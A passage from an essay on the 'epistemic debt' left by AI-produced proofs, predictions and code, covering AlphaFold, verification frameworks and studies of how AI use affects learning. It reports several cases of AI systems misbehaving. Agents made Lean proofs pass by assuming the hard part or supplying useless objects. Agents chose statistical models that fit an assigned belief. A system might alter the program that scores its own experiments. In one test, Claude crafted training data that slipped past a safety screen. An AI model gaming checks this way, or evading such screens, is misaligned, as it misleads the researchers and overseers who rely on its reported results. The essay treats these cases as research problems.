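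Their project also shows that checking lemmas one at a time is not enough to stop errors from spreading. On 29 April only one step, in the main theorem, was still marked as unproved, but 114 of the 283 statements on the project's list were unfinished. The agents had made some proofs pass by assuming the hard part. In one case the paper needed objects close to a given measurement, and an agent supplied an unrelated object that met the formal conditions but was useless in the next step. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of steps marked as unproved rose from one to as many as ten.

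### Failures nobody can trace

In the summer of 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland installed a routine update to the software that processed its transactions. Afterwards, millions of customers could not withdraw money, make payments or check their balances. Zittrain reports that one man spent a weekend in jail because he could not pay his bail, and that a couple were told to leave the home they had just bought because their final payment had not gone through. The disruption lasted for days while staff tried to find out what had gone wrong, rebuild the damaged data and rerun transactions in the right order.

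When nobody knows why a system has failed, people usually try undoing the last change. The bank's staff removed the update without first testing what would happen, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator that fined the bank in 2014. The old version of the software turned out to be incompatible with the new one.

The outage is a case of technical debt, so it is only an analogy for epistemic debt. People had written every program involved, and investigators could eventually say what had gone wrong. Many banks still depend on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, but they can look for a retired programmer who knows it. Zittrain argues that no such person exists for a trained model, because nobody has ever known how it reaches its answers. A bank looking for a fault in such a model could take much longer to find it, or never find it.

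Ginac describes how AI-written code can lead to the same position. An engineer who is new to a system gives an error message to an AI model and installs the fix it suggests. When that fails, the engineer gives the model the new error message, and this may happen dozens of times. Each failure is as puzzling as the first because nobody has worked out how the system behaves. Rewriting a program from scratch used to force programmers to understand it, but asking an AI model for a new version does not. Ginac proposes that whenever a change's failure could affect many services or users, engineers work through the change themselves rather than just approve it in a review. No study has yet tested the proposal.

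Unread proofs could be hard to repair for the same reason. If somebody fixed a kernel bug that had affected an unread proof of several million lines, Lean would report the step that no longer passed, but nobody would know whether the theorem needed that step or only a weaker one. AI systems might well find a repair anyway. Agents carried out the repairs in Lu and colleagues' project, though people decided whether the paper or the Lean code was wrong. A repair would also be less urgent for mathematicians than for customers who cannot reach their money.

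### How much harm a failure does

When the proof about the low-degree test failed, it cost researchers months of work and left some results without proofs, but few people outside the field had any reason to notice. A false theorem in pure mathematics may do no harm if nobody has read it.

Boeing fitted more powerful engines to its 737 Max without redesigning the whole aircraft. The engines tended to push the nose up, so the company added software that pushed it down, and expected pilots to know what to do if the software acted on a false sensor reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Zittrain also treats this as technical debt, because a series of small changes together made a familiar aircraft unpredictable.

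The chance that a result is wrong is therefore a poor guide to how urgently it needs an explanation. A drug that causes a fatal interaction in one patient in 10,000 will kill about 100 of every million people who take it, whereas a theorem with a 10% chance of being false will cause no deaths if nobody uses it.

People can start using a result long after others have judged it harmless. For example, engineers might use an old theorem to argue that a medical device is safe, without knowing that nobody ever understood its proof. Zittrain's proposed balance sheet of unexplained answers would need to record who relies on each one, and somebody would have to update it whenever a new use appeared.

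## Trusting automated research in the sciences

A program can check a theorem using only its proof. No proof assistant can certify that a drug lowers blood pressure or that a protein has a certain shape, because those claims depend on what happens in the world. Lean, for example, could confirm that a trial's statistics follow from its data, but not that the nurses measured the right patients.

When scientists cannot follow the reasoning behind a claim, they decide whether to trust it by looking at how often the method has been right before, asking another team to repeat the work, testing whether the method predicts results not yet seen, and checking the data and code for mistakes. They can do the same with an AI system. But these checks only support claims about cases similar to those already tested. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume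 for the sake of argument that AI does science better than people, and still point out that it might not stay accurate in a new area. To find out, people need a check that does not rely entirely on the AI systems themselves.

### Reliable answers about proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. It learned from families of related sequences and from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have determined by experiment. Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues explain in *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026) that amino acids touching in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. A pair that changes together is therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

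*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold does not derive a protein's shape from a compact theory of folding. The case for trusting it therefore rests on tests. The main one is CASP, a competition that has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have determined but not yet published. The organisers release only the sequences, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors score them blind. Since the structures are not public, no team can have trained on them, which rules out the most obvious kind of data leakage.

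AlphaFold 2 far outperformed earlier systems in the 2020 round of CASP, which tests methods for predicting protein structures. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) called the prediction of single domains (compact units within a protein) nearly solved by the 2024 round, because the best predictions got the overall fold right every time. Groups of proteins that bind together are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of these targets were highly challenging, and that each team got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right. Modelling for the next round ended on 31 August 2026, and CASP scheduled the conference for December.

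One of the 2024 targets shows the limits of a good track record. Experimenters had cut a piece out of a longer viral protein, which left a fragment of one domain attached to another. Most models showed the fragment as an extended helix, but in the experiment it had folded back against the neighbouring domain, probably because of the cut. Researchers already knew that AlphaFold 2 handles cuts and mutations poorly. These changes often produce sequences that do not exist in nature, so a record built on natural proteins is weak evidence of how accurate AlphaFold will be on them. AlphaFold also provides no theory from which users could predict when a cut matters.

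Biologists nevertheless use the predictions widely. They annotate the proteins of whole genomes, look for drugs that fit a predicted shape, and design new proteins. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures of poor quality, and suggest that a mismatch could also help biologists find errors in experiments. A wrong prediction does limited harm in many of these uses, because a chemist who picks a compound from a predicted shape still has to test it in the laboratory.

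### What the predictions leave unexplained

*How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) divides the protein folding problem into three questions: how a protein's sequence encodes its folding, what mechanism it folds by, and whether people can predict its final structure. AlphaFold has largely answered the third question, but it reveals almost nothing about the other two.

The mechanism is puzzling because proteins fold too quickly to find their shapes by random search. If each of 100 links in a chain could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take some 10²⁸ years, yet most proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds.

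Biologists have two main explanations of how proteins fold. In the funnel model, a protein can start folding almost anywhere and take any of a huge number of routes, as long as each route lowers its energy. In the foldon model, pieces of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold one after another in a fixed order. Experiments on cytochrome c and ribonuclease H found the same intermediate stages in the same order each time, which favours the foldon model. But those are only two proteins, and Bustamante and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved.

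Researchers have tried to learn how proteins fold from structure prediction programs, which produce intermediate shapes before the final one. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025) describes a 2022 test by Outeiral and colleagues, who compared these shapes with data on how proteins actually fold. A crude rule based only on the length of the chain beat every structure predictor, scoring 0.739 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The programs evidently don't reach the right shape by the same steps as a protein.

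The gap matters most for diseases in which proteins misfold. In Alzheimer's disease, abnormal clumps of protein can begin to form 20 years before symptoms appear, yet many people who have them stay well for long periods. Griffié and colleagues point out that doctors cannot tell from a correct prediction of a protein's normal shape whether the protein will fold properly in a cell or turn into a harmful form. Some researchers are now trying to predict the intermediate stages of folding too, as the title of *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) indicates.

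Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026), in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations*, treat describing data, predicting new observations, intervening successfully and founding a technology as separate achievements. AlphaFold has managed some of these, so it is not a failure as science. The epistemic debt consists of the open questions about protein folding that people may regard as settled because of AlphaFold's success.

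### Three illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn of a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". They describe three mistaken beliefs that could keep scientists from noticing the problem.

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they think they understand something more deeply than they do. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which AI help raised people's scores on law school admission questions by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at diagrams of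 how an AI system had reached a decision. Adding an AI-written explanation increased their trust in the system and their sense that they understood the decision. The experiment didn't measure their actual understanding, which may also have improved. These studies are only indirect evidence about scientists working in their own field.

The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that researchers are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. There is reasonable evidence that AI use narrows research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, though most of their data predate language models. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had newer systems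 generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, each based on five existing papers. The ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers from the same areas, even though Tang and Yang had asked for novel ones. They also covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research keywords, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same starting papers.

Part of the 7.5% may come from the design, because an idea that blends five papers is likely to land nearer the middle of a field than a single paper does. Four of the five language models were fairly small, but the exception, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas. By contrast, *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* found a link between AI and creative research that was stronger when scientists adapted the AI to their own question. None of these studies measured how widely scientists thought they were searching, so the studies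 can show that science is narrowing, but not that scientists are under an illusion about it.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or can represent every point of view. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) ran the most direct test of this belief in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave AI agents the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but told some agents that they held one belief and others that they held the opposite. They did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

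The two groups of agents reported systematically different effects on all four questions in the study. On immigration, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round but then moved apart. When a result conflicted with their assigned belief, agents tended to look for a reason to make adjustments that would remove it, and they tended to end by reporting a model that suited the belief. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes.

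The experiment shows that an AI analyst can take on whatever view somebody gives it, but not which way it leans when nobody has told it what to believe. The results also suggest that replacing a partisan researcher with an AI system does not necessarily make the analysis neutral, since the same researcher may write the instructions.

Several psychologists have replied that such illusions are much older than AI. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, find them even in the use of linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. Scientists sometimes discover the limits of their understanding when they have to explain something to people who keep asking questions, but science rewards them for sounding sure. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends formal models and preregistration, which means committing to an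 analysis before seeing the results. Preregistration would stop an agent from trying 100 models and reporting the most convenient one. Committing to only part of the analysis may not be enough. When Miao and colleagues specified in advance the quantity that all the agents had to estimate, similar gaps remained.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) uses the name "Epistemia" for a situation in which a plausible answer gives people a feeling of knowing although they haven't judged the answer themselves. The paper attributes this to language models, which it describes as continuing patterns of text without forming beliefs about the world. The mathematical results of 2026 make that description a poor guide to what AI can do. However, the feeling doesn't depend on the description being right, because a person can accept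 a correct answer as thoughtlessly as a wrong one.

### The verification debt framework

The November 2026 commentary *Managing Verification Debt*, by Abdulkadir Celik and Bashir Al-Hashimi, proposes a way to keep track of what researchers have not yet checked. It attributes this debt to two pressures. The first, "temporal asymmetry", is that AI produces an analysis in moments, while an expert may need days to read the sources or repeat the experiment. Even one short sentence can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. The second is a "cognitive gap" between the effort a check requires and the expertise and attention the researcher has. Reading faster would not close this gap if the material lies outside the researcher's field.

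An unchecked idea becomes a debt when other work relies on it. Suppose an AI system suggests treating missing blood pressure readings as normal. The suggestion does no harm while everybody regards it as a guess. The debt begins when a researcher uses it to decide which patients to include, and it grows with every result that depends on that choice.

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map of the project, which they call a topology. It links questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and records who or what produced each one and whether anybody has checked it. If the assumption about missing readings turns out to be wrong, the researchers can follow the links to every claim they need to recheck. They can also use the map to find circular support, where several claims support one another but nothing else supports any of them. Before the project passes a "decision gate",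 a named person must either check the claims that the next stage relies on or openly accept the risk of leaving them unchecked. A companion piece, *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), adds that AI can help to justify a claim but cannot provide the final justification for its own claims.

Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework. They suggest comparing projects that use a map with ordinary AI-assisted work to see whether researchers catch more errors and can still explain their work without AI. They also warn that a tidy diagram may lend authority to a weak argument, and that a box marked "checked" may hide a careless check. Another worry is that the people who would have to maintain the map already lack time.

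*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) proposes reducing that effort by using work that researchers already do. Researchers who read a paper closely would record which claims they had checked and in which version. Institutions could then direct scarce expert time to research that is uncertain, important or neglected. This too is a proposal, and its value would depend on how honestly readers report what they checked.

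### What a clean sample shows

When there are too many results to check, an expert can check a random sample. Suppose an AI system has produced 100,000 results, and an expert examines 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all the results were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it would be lower if more were wrong. The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

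If a sample of *n* results contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors. A single error among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Even an error rate just under 1% would leave almost 1,000 wrong results among the 100,000, and the sample doesn't show how serious they are.

The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every error in the sample. If the expert notices only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%, and if the expert notices only one in ten, it rises to about 10%. The sample sets no limit for kinds of error that the expert never notices.

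The study by Miao and colleagues contains an error of this kind. They asked reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics to look for major mistakes in 40 of the agents' analyses, without saying that AI had produced them. Most of the reviewers passed 31 of the 40, and an AI reviewer passed 137 of the full set of 160. Analyses on both sides of each question passed because the reported methods were usually defensible. The problem was the selection from 100 attempts, which the summaries did not show, so reading the agents' logs would have helped where checking more summaries would not.

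A sample is even less informative if the errors are hidden. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected solutions that AI systems found, warns that a system may find it easier to exploit the research equipment than to do honest research. If a system has changed the program that scores its experiments, every score an expert samples will match the records, but all the scores may be wrong. As with lemmas, errors may also share a cause, so 300 results from one faulty instrument amount to little more than one independent check.

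### Judging research that AI runs

AI systems can now take a project from the question to the written report. Miao and colleagues' agents tried 100 models in one analysis, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. *AI Finds A Way* includes cases in which AI designed quantum optics experiments that had seemed impossible and found unexpected ways to control fusion reactors. These results are relatively easy to judge, because physicists can build the experiment or run the reactor and see whether it works.

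AI companies also use their models to study AI safety. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers did not want. Claude could practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

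People can judge this result without knowing how Claude found it, by putting the data through the screen, training the small model and observing what it does. A negative result would have been much harder to interpret. If Claude had found no harmful data, the screen might have been good, or Claude might have searched badly or not really tried. Safety decisions often depend on negative results, such as a report that an AI system examined a new model and found nothing dangerous. People can test such a system by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, but the count is weak evidence of whether it would find faults that nobody has thought of.

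Human reviewers can still check AI-run research in several ways. They can ask whether the measurement fits the question, rerun the code, and demand a prediction about data that did not exist when the AI did its work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) finds that examining code, data and records of what a program did reveals failures that reading a paper alone misses. It also reports that AI checkers did poorly at finding significant errors in published papers, but newer models may do better.

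Reviewers can also check how unusual a reported result is among all the reasonable analyses of the same data. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme. They estimate it by having AI agents carry out many analyses and log them all. When they applied it to the human teams that had studied immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5%, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same range. At $1.68 each, 100 further analyses would cost a reviewer $168. However, AI agents decide which analyses count as reasonable, so a blind spot they share would distort the m-value.

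Reviewers cannot tell from a paper whether its authors formed their own interpretation before they asked an AI system. Heidari and Mohseni therefore suggest testing something observable, whether a named author can defend each conclusion without AI. They would let AI check the statistics, code and references, while a human reviewer evaluates the central argument and takes responsibility for the verdict. Authors would also state whether anyone can explain a result that AI found, and researchers who later rely on an unexplained result would have to say so. These labels would give other researchers some of the information that Zittrain wanted in a balance sheet.

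### Findings without a method

All of these checks require access to the work. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced results that outsiders could not examine. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, because a full account could help attackers. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

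Outsiders have some reason to believe them. Two competitors reported similar findings, and both brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that month, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency had also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the US government had briefed the agency, and the public does not know how much of the work the agency checked independently.

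In cryptography, people can sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining it. If somebody multiplies two large secret primes and publishes only the product, anyone else who can name the primes has shown that they can factor it, and checking the answer takes one multiplication. However, a demonstration like this would reveal which kind of cryptography was weak, and the companies had decided not to reveal that. It would also leave their most reassuring claim untested, because without the method, outside experts could not judge whether the same idea might extend to the newer standards.

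## Effects on students and working experts

Experts mostly learn to judge unfamiliar results by doing similar work themselves. If AI does the work instead, fewer people may later be able to explain, check or repair what it produces. People would then have to turn to AI more often, which would leave them with even less practice. Meng's economic model of cognitive debt includes a loop of this kind. Experiments give fairly good evidence for the first part of the loop, the loss of understanding, especially in software, where researchers have measured how well people understand code they wrote with AI. There is much less evidence that people who lose understanding then rely on AI more.

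### The theory in a programmer's head

Programmers worried about lost understanding long before AI could write code. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a team that wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first team. Even so, several of the additions they proposed ignored the compiler's structure and would have ruined its simplicity. The first team spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years of their additions, the original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

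Naur concluded that no documentation could fully convey the first team's theory of the program, the understanding that let them see how best to fit in a change. Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. Its users notice only when they ask for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. For a program to stay alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already know it, much as music students learn an instrument by playing it under supervision.

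Naur says that trying to rebuild a theory from the documentation alone is "at best costly" and may produce a different theory from the original. This is easier to believe than his claim in the same passage that rebuilding it is "strictly impossible", which goes too far. Programmers today can also ask an AI system to explain old code.

Margaret-Anne Storey's student team, mentioned earlier, had lost its theory of how its program worked by the seventh or eighth week of the course. In *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt to Cognitive Debt* (2026), Storey recalls that the students could not make even simple changes without breaking something. She does not say in the post that AI had written their code. But in LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt*, she describes a similar team in which one member supervised the AI that wrote the code and the others could not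 follow it. When somebody asked for a change, that member admitted that they could not make it either. According to Tech Lead Journal's *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, teams on her course could build a first version of a product in minutes, so they had little chance to learn how it worked.

In the April 2026 paper on epistemological debt, Ginac argues that AI also disrupts the apprenticeship Naur relied on. After earlier kinds of automation arrived, people who had done the job by hand could still train their successors. Now newcomers hand the work to AI before they have formed a theory of the system, while their experienced colleagues stop working through changes and let their own theories go out of date, so the newcomers have nobody to work alongside. Ginac has experimental support for the claim about newcomers, but no direct measurements of experienced programmers losing track of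 systems they once knew.

### Finding errors in AI-written code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well programmers understand code they have just produced with AI. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers, all with at least basic knowledge of Java. The three small tasks were to remove the last line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. Each participant did one task by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Oertel and colleagues varied which task went with which method. They did not tell participants that the study was about understanding, in case this led them to study their code unusually closely.

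The experimenter then secretly put four errors into each program a participant had produced, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or making a count one too high. A ready-made program for the third task contained five errors. Participants had to find the errors without running the code or asking AI.

| | Code written by hand | Code written with AI | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
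| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted for differences between people and tasks | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found errors that people spotted by remembering the original code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People took about 22% less time to find each error in code they had written by hand than in code they had written with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%. They still found errors in their AI-assisted code more than twice as fast as in unfamiliar code, so they evidently learned something about their own code by writing prompts and fitting the answers together.

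In this experiment, programming took 14 and a half minutes with AI and nearly 25 without, while searching the AI-assisted programs for errors took only 30 seconds longer. At that rate, a programmer could return to the code 20 times before using up the ten minutes saved. However, participants missed about one extra error for every three AI-assisted programs, and in real software a single missed error could take much more than ten minutes to deal with.

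Participants who kept more of the chatbot's code, and those who pasted in the task description instead of writing their own prompts, took longer to find each error. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self". Others were less aware of a gap in their understanding. Of the 33 who rated how well they understood the two programs, 18 gave both the same score, though everyone agreed that they generally understand AI-written code less well than their own.

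The experiment has several limits. The programs were tiny, and participants searched them in the same session, while the code they had typed was still fresh in their minds. Memory of the code explains part of the advantage of writing it by hand, and that memory may fade within weeks. The chatbot also used a fairly small model. A stronger one might leave people with less to do and so less to learn, or it might write code closer to what they expected.

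Many programmers now use AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision and may widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026) in which 54 students built a website. Those who used an agent could answer substantially fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. However, in an experiment with 21 people, Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no major overall difference in understanding between those with and without AI, though the people who let AI steer their work had trouble explaining the code or applying it to something new.

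### What programmers say about their own projects

In their October 2026 study, Tavantzis and colleagues collected accounts from real projects in 76 written sources, mostly blog posts and articles by practitioners, from February 2025 to September 2026. Many of these writers say that a lack of understanding goes unnoticed as long as the code works and passes its tests, and becomes apparent when somebody has to change the code or deal with a failure. One writer describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation. Reviewers also read code less closely because there is more of it, so they learn less from reviews than they used to.

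Some writers think the problem is much older than AI. One calls it "a human problem that AI amplifies", and programmers have always copied code and used libraries they did not fully understand. Another writer agrees but thinks the scale is new. Naur's compiler is evidence for both views, because programmers ruined its structure without AI but took ten years.

Most of the proposed remedies are familiar, including smaller changes, pair programming, and written records of why a team made each decision. These may work if the problem is also an old one. A newer idea is to have an AI agent quiz developers about a change and block the change until they can explain it. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) also suggests that AI could make a team's thinking more visible if people use it deliberately. Some writers accept a shallow understanding of prototypes that they will soon throw away. Tavantzis and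 colleagues leave testing these practices to future research.

The 76 sources are not fully independent, because many were responses to Storey's first post, which made the term "cognitive debt" popular. More of them appeared in March 2026, just after that post, than in any other month. Storey is also one of the study's authors. The sources suggest that the loop might close when developers who no longer understand their system have to rely on AI for decisions they cannot evaluate. Tavantzis and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied this systematically. A survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), which Oertel and colleagues cite, linked routine, trusting use of AI with less reflection and critical thinking. But a survey cannot show whether AI made the students less reflective or less reflective students used AI more.

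### Learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what happens when programmers use AI to work with a tool they have never used before. They gave 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half of the 52 had access to an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

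The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin call 17%, though it is closer to 15%. It was not significantly faster either, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

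Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
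| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. People without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Most of the high scorers with AI therefore did about as well as people without it, and only two did much better.

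Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of what people remember in the long run. InfoQ (2026) also quotes a commentator who points out that the experiment concerns learning something new, not programming in general. Earlier research by Anthropic found that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80% when developers already have the skills. In the first two pilot studies, roughly a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, which suggests that it is hard to get people to practise without help.

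*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports a much larger experiment on school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest without AI.

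Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The students overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Neither they nor a teacher could have predicted the lower test scores from the practice work, since both groups with AI did better in practice.

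Other studies of learners found similar effects, but their evidence is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. AI may not have caused this difference, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. Ahmad (2026) analysed 621 diaries by students on software projects and, in Oertel and colleagues' summary, found that the students accepted AI-written code as a black box. Diaries can show how students build up epistemic debt, but they don't measure how much.

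The best-known study, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), adds little to the evidence. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, and those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain areas and felt the least ownership of their essays. Only 18 people took part in the final session, which tested how people wrote after switching methods. Weaker connectivity may also just mean that writing took less effort, and it does not measure understanding.

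### Skills that experts already have

There is less evidence that AI erodes skills people have already mastered. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

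If AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups of doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. The result also concerns attention and visual skill rather than understanding, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma can still explain what one is and why it matters. The study is therefore better evidence that experts become dependent on a tool than that they lose the knowledge behind their work.

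### When AI helps people learn

Using AI can also improve what people can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people. Those with access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, enough to lift an average person above about 61% of the others. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they had to work alone.

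The same paper reports trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In both cases people chose what to ask, so part of the contrast may again reflect existing differences between them.

Bastani and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they decided which students got which chatbot. It is the best evidence that an AI tool's design can prevent harm to learning, though it does not show that the tool improved learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, found that a system barred from giving answers could help students manage their own learning.

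People can also learn when AI gives them the answers. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people that used worked solutions to mathematics problems. People who received ChatGPT's solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people who received human tutors' solutions. The two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had also let AI write their code before they asked about it.

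AI use seems to help people if they still do the reasoning they will later have to do alone, and to harm them if they don't. One student might read an AI-written proof and then try to reconstruct it, while another copies the same proof and moves on. A teacher can only find out which happened by giving the student a new problem to solve without AI, preferably some time later.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* describes a 2026 analysis that combined studies of AI in science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses. The analysis first found a positive average effect on learning, but the effect disappeared after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Results also varied widely between studies, with about 96% of the variation beyond what chance would explain. Differences in students' prior knowledge are one likely reason. In a study of beginners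 that the same review cites, stronger students ignored AI's poor suggestions, while some struggling students followed them further off course. AI explanations may therefore give the least help to struggling students, who need it most.

### Training new mathematicians

Today's doctoral students will have to do much of the work of explaining the mathematical results of 2026. Doctoral students have traditionally learned which approaches are promising and which questions are worth asking by spending years working through the details of technical arguments. AI can now do much of this work for them. In Northwest Quantum Nexus' *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a group of machine learning theorists describe taking three weeks to write a 50-page paper that would normally have taken months. They supplied rough outlines of the proofs, and AI filled in the details.

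The starter problems most at risk from AI are those a student can solve by doing a long calculation, completing a proof whose outline an adviser already knows, or applying a standard argument from a neighbouring field. AI is particularly good at the last of these because it can draw on the standard methods of many fields. Advisers could give these problems to students because they were within reach, though few were important in themselves. Advisers can still set them as exercises, but students may struggle to publish the answers or use them to get a job.

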